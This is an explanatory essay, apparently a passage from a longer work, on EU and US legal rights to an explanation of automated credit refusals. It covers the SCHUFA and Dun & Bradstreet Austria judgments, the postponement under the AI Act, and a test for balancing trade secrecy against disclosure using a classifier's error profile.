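Lenders often buy a credit score from another company and make the final decision themselves, which raises the question of who must answer for the automated part. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law.)

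SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

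Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it significantly affects the person. The CJEU held that calculating a score meets all three conditions by itself if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

The main argument for this reading is that OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would have owed her no information about the logic because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have provided any because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

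The CJEU took its description of how lenders use the score from the Wiesbaden court (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and its holding depends on that description. If a loan officer in fact weighed the score against ten other considerations, calculating the score would probably not count as a decision, and OQ would again have had nobody to ask for an explanation.

The applicant's lender uses its own classifier, and a loan officer reads the label from a screen. If the officer follows the label in almost every case, the same reasoning should apply, since a lender could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each label as a formality. This is an inference, because the judgment concerned two separate companies.

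Once the score counts as a decision, it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Germany had a law that might have authorised it, which allowed lenders to use a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data behind it were relevant to the prediction. This comes close to requiring justification for the output. But the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law met the requirements of Article 22, because it regulated how lenders used scores and not how agencies produced them.

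### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a woman, CK, a mobile contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency objected that this was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the agency. It found that CK couldn't understand her score from what the agency had told her, which was only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

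The agency then provided nothing more, and the Viennese authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The second court noticed that the score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit. The agency seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

An expert appointed by that court said CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. The expert also said she should get a list of scores produced by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

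Instead of adopting the list, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. In Durán and Formanek's terms, someone with the formula has access to the steps but may be unable to survey them.

Because of the word "actually", a lender must tell the applicant its motivating reasons, the ones that led to the refusal. A sound argument for the refusal may supply a normative reason, but it doesn't satisfy the law if it played no part in the decision.

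The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, so a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the law. The applicant's lender could write that it would have accepted her with either no past default or a long residence. But she must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and neither change involves her income. The letter should therefore also list all three features and their values.

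The CJEU also held that complexity does not excuse anyone from explaining a decision. A lender can find a counterfactual even for a network that nobody understands, but the counterfactual may not reveal the "principles" the network applied. If a court required those principles, it would be unlawful to use some networks for decisions of this kind, because nobody could provide the explanation.

The CJEU held that an organisation claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it, if any, the person affected may see. It also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

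CK can check her data by asking to see them, including the credit profile that the phone company received, but the judgment gives her no similar way to check the explanation. If the agency again explained a calculation it hadn't used, she might notice only because the result didn't fit the explanation, as happened the first time.

### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

Article 22 doesn't cover a loan officer who considers the classifier's label and then decides for himself. Article 86 of the EU AI Act does, because the decision need only be based on the output of a high-risk AI system. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the *deployer*,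 the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is hard to say whether it applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. It postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers must do. For credit assessment, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

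Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment didn't change its wording or its date. According to a law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendment didn't postpone apply from 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, the right to an explanation is therefore already in force.

This reading has two difficulties. The first is that the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply yet. One could reply that Article 86 refers to a list of systems in an annex, and that the list already exists. The second difficulty is more serious. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed date of December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. This limit applies to every credit classifier now in use, although systems meant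 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Taken literally, this means no private lender owes an explanation under Article 86 before then, and a lender that never significantly redesigns its classifier might never owe one. A court could decide otherwise, but the applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 now.

She keeps her rights under the GDPR in the meantime. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), which shows the amended text, retains the clause under which the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. The amendment doesn't alter Article 22 either. (The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025.)

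### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must give her its specific reasons or tell her that she may request them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't give "you failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.

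The duty covers more refusals than Article 22 does, but it can require less explanation of each one. The official commentary on Regulation B says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the running example, the applicant would learn that a past default and her length of residence counted against her, which is useful if the default isn't hers. She wouldn't learn that a long residence would have got her the loan.

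### What the refused applicant could demand

The table shows what each duty contributes to the three components and which of the applicant's possible questions it answers: what caused the decision, whether the decision is accurate, or whether it is acceptable.

| Duty | Input | Procedure | Output | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | No | Only what the result was | Grounds for accuracy, but only of the data |
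| Information about the logic (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Which data the lender used | Yes, in plain terms | How the result arose, not whether it is correct | Causal explanation |
| Human review (GDPR, Article 22(3)) | She can dispute it | She can dispute it | She can dispute it | None guaranteed, though she can ask for a moral justification |
| Safeguards in a law that authorises the decision (GDPR, Article 22(2)(b)) | The lender must correct errors | The statistical methods must be appropriate | In part, through those methods | Grounds for accuracy, which the lender need not show her |
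| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | In part | The system's role | The main elements of the decision | Causal explanation, perhaps with some moral justification |
| Reasons for refusing credit (United States) | The factors that counted most | In part | No | Causal explanation |

Suppose the applicant lives in the EU and her refusal falls under Article 22. She should begin with the credit agency that reported the default, because she can demand her file and have the debt removed if it belongs to someone with the same name. From the lender, she can demand the three values it entered and an explanation of how they led to a refusal. She can then ask for a human reviewer and explain that she hasn't lived at her address for long because she moved to look after her mother.

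These steps could fill the gaps in her knowledge of the input and the procedure, but they would add almost nothing to what she knows about the output. Neither judgment requires the lender to tell her how earlier borrowers with her values repaid, or that the classifier is right about only 40% of the borrowers under 25 whom it refuses.

The GDPR also doesn't give her a right to a good reason for the refusal. Article 22 entitles her to contest it but doesn't set the standard by which the reviewer must judge her objection. He could accept that the story about her mother is true and still confirm the refusal because the lender's policy makes no exception for carers. The GDPR leaves most of the moral question of whether the policy should make one to the lender.

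If the officer really does weigh the label against other things, the person affected is worse off. She could still see her data, but she couldn't use Article 22 of the GDPR to demand the logic behind the label, and Article 86 of the AI Act would probably not help her yet.

### When secrecy should give way

Lenders typically justify withholding the information an applicant still lacks by arguing that borrowers would game the system and competitors would copy it. The CJEU tells authorities and courts to weigh trade secrecy claims but gives them little guidance on how. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes a test.

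A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has its own interests and is hard to monitor. Cofone and Strandburg treat public authorities, and to varying degrees private decision-makers, as agents of the public. An agent may hide its method to protect the public from cheats, or to conceal bias and carelessness. The public can't tell which from the agent's own claims, so the agent shouldn't be the one to decide what to disclose.

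This is easier to accept for a city council than for a bank, which most people would regard as an agent of its shareholders. But even if a bank isn't an agent of the public, a lender that benefits from secrecy is a poor judge of whether secrecy benefits everyone else.

By *gaming*, Cofone and Strandburg mean behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of it only if four conditions hold:

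- The features are imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- People can change the disclosed features.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change improves how people look without improving their true eligibility.

The lender's rule shows how hard these conditions are to meet. A borrower can't undo a past default, so telling her that it counts gives her no way to manipulate the decision. She can find steadier work, but that would probably make her more likely to repay, which is what the lender wants.

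Residence is the difficult feature, because it is an imperfect stand-in for reliability and staying at the same address may take a borrower very little effort. Whether staying put to get a loan is gaming depends on why residence goes with repayment. The borrower improves her real prospects if settling down makes people more careful with money, but only her score if long residence is just a sign of a secure job. A lender that doesn't know which explanation is true can't show that disclosure would lead to gaming. This lack of knowledge is link opacity in Facchini and Termine's sense, and it undermines the lender's argument for keeping the rule secret.

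Complex models are even harder to game, because a borrower who faces hundreds of interacting features can't tell which combination to change. Cofone and Strandburg add that nobody can game the choice of goal, training data or type of model, because only the developers control those.

The argument for trade secrecy is that companies will stop investing in better systems if competitors can copy them for free. Cofone and Strandburg accept this in principle but think it often fails in practice. If a public authority builds its own system, taxpayers have already paid for it. If the authority commissions a system, the price can include the cost of development. A private company may recover its investment through a head start or a patent.

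They also observe that trade secrets in industry usually don't last, because competitors can take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. But a lender keeps its classifier in-house, so competitors may have no chance to examine it, and the secret could last much longer than the investment justifies. In the running example, there is hardly any investment to protect, since any competitor could think of a rule about income, defaults and residence.

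If one of these arguments has some force, the next step in the test is to examine the system's *error profile*, which is how often it is wrong, in which direction, and about which groups. If error rates differ greatly between groups, or one kind of mistake is much more common than another, there is a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker can rebut by explaining the pattern. Error rates are a convenient trigger because publishing them reveals nothing that a borrower could exploit or a competitor could copy.

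The lender's test results would trigger the presumption. The classifier was wrong about 30% of borrowers under 25 but only 3.7% of the rest (350 of 9,500). In 120 of its 150 mistakes about the younger group, it rejected people who had repaid, and in the other 30 it approved people who hadn't.

The lender could answer that it has to be cautious because an unpaid loan costs it nine times what a repaid one earns. That would explain why it makes more of one kind of mistake. It also illustrates the conflict of interest, because the lender loses money on a bad loan while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the borrower. But to explain why the classifier is eight times as likely to be wrong about young people, the lender might have to reveal how few of them were in its training data. Cofone and Strandburg think that decision-makers can usually disclose such facts safely, even when the gaming or trade-secret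 argument is sound.

The lender can also disclose different information to different audiences. It might give the applicant the features and her values for them, publish its error rates, and show the full model only to an auditor. This fits the CJEU's procedure, in which a court or authority sees more than the applicant does.

The test has a weakness in lending, however, because once the classifier is in use, the lender doesn't find out which of the people it refused would have repaid. A classifier that wrongly refused nearly everyone under 25 could soon have a very good error profile. A regulator would have to look at refusal rates too, or require the lender to accept a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

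An error profile also wouldn't reveal one wrong entry in the applicant's file, so the test can't replace her right to see her data and learn how the lender used them.
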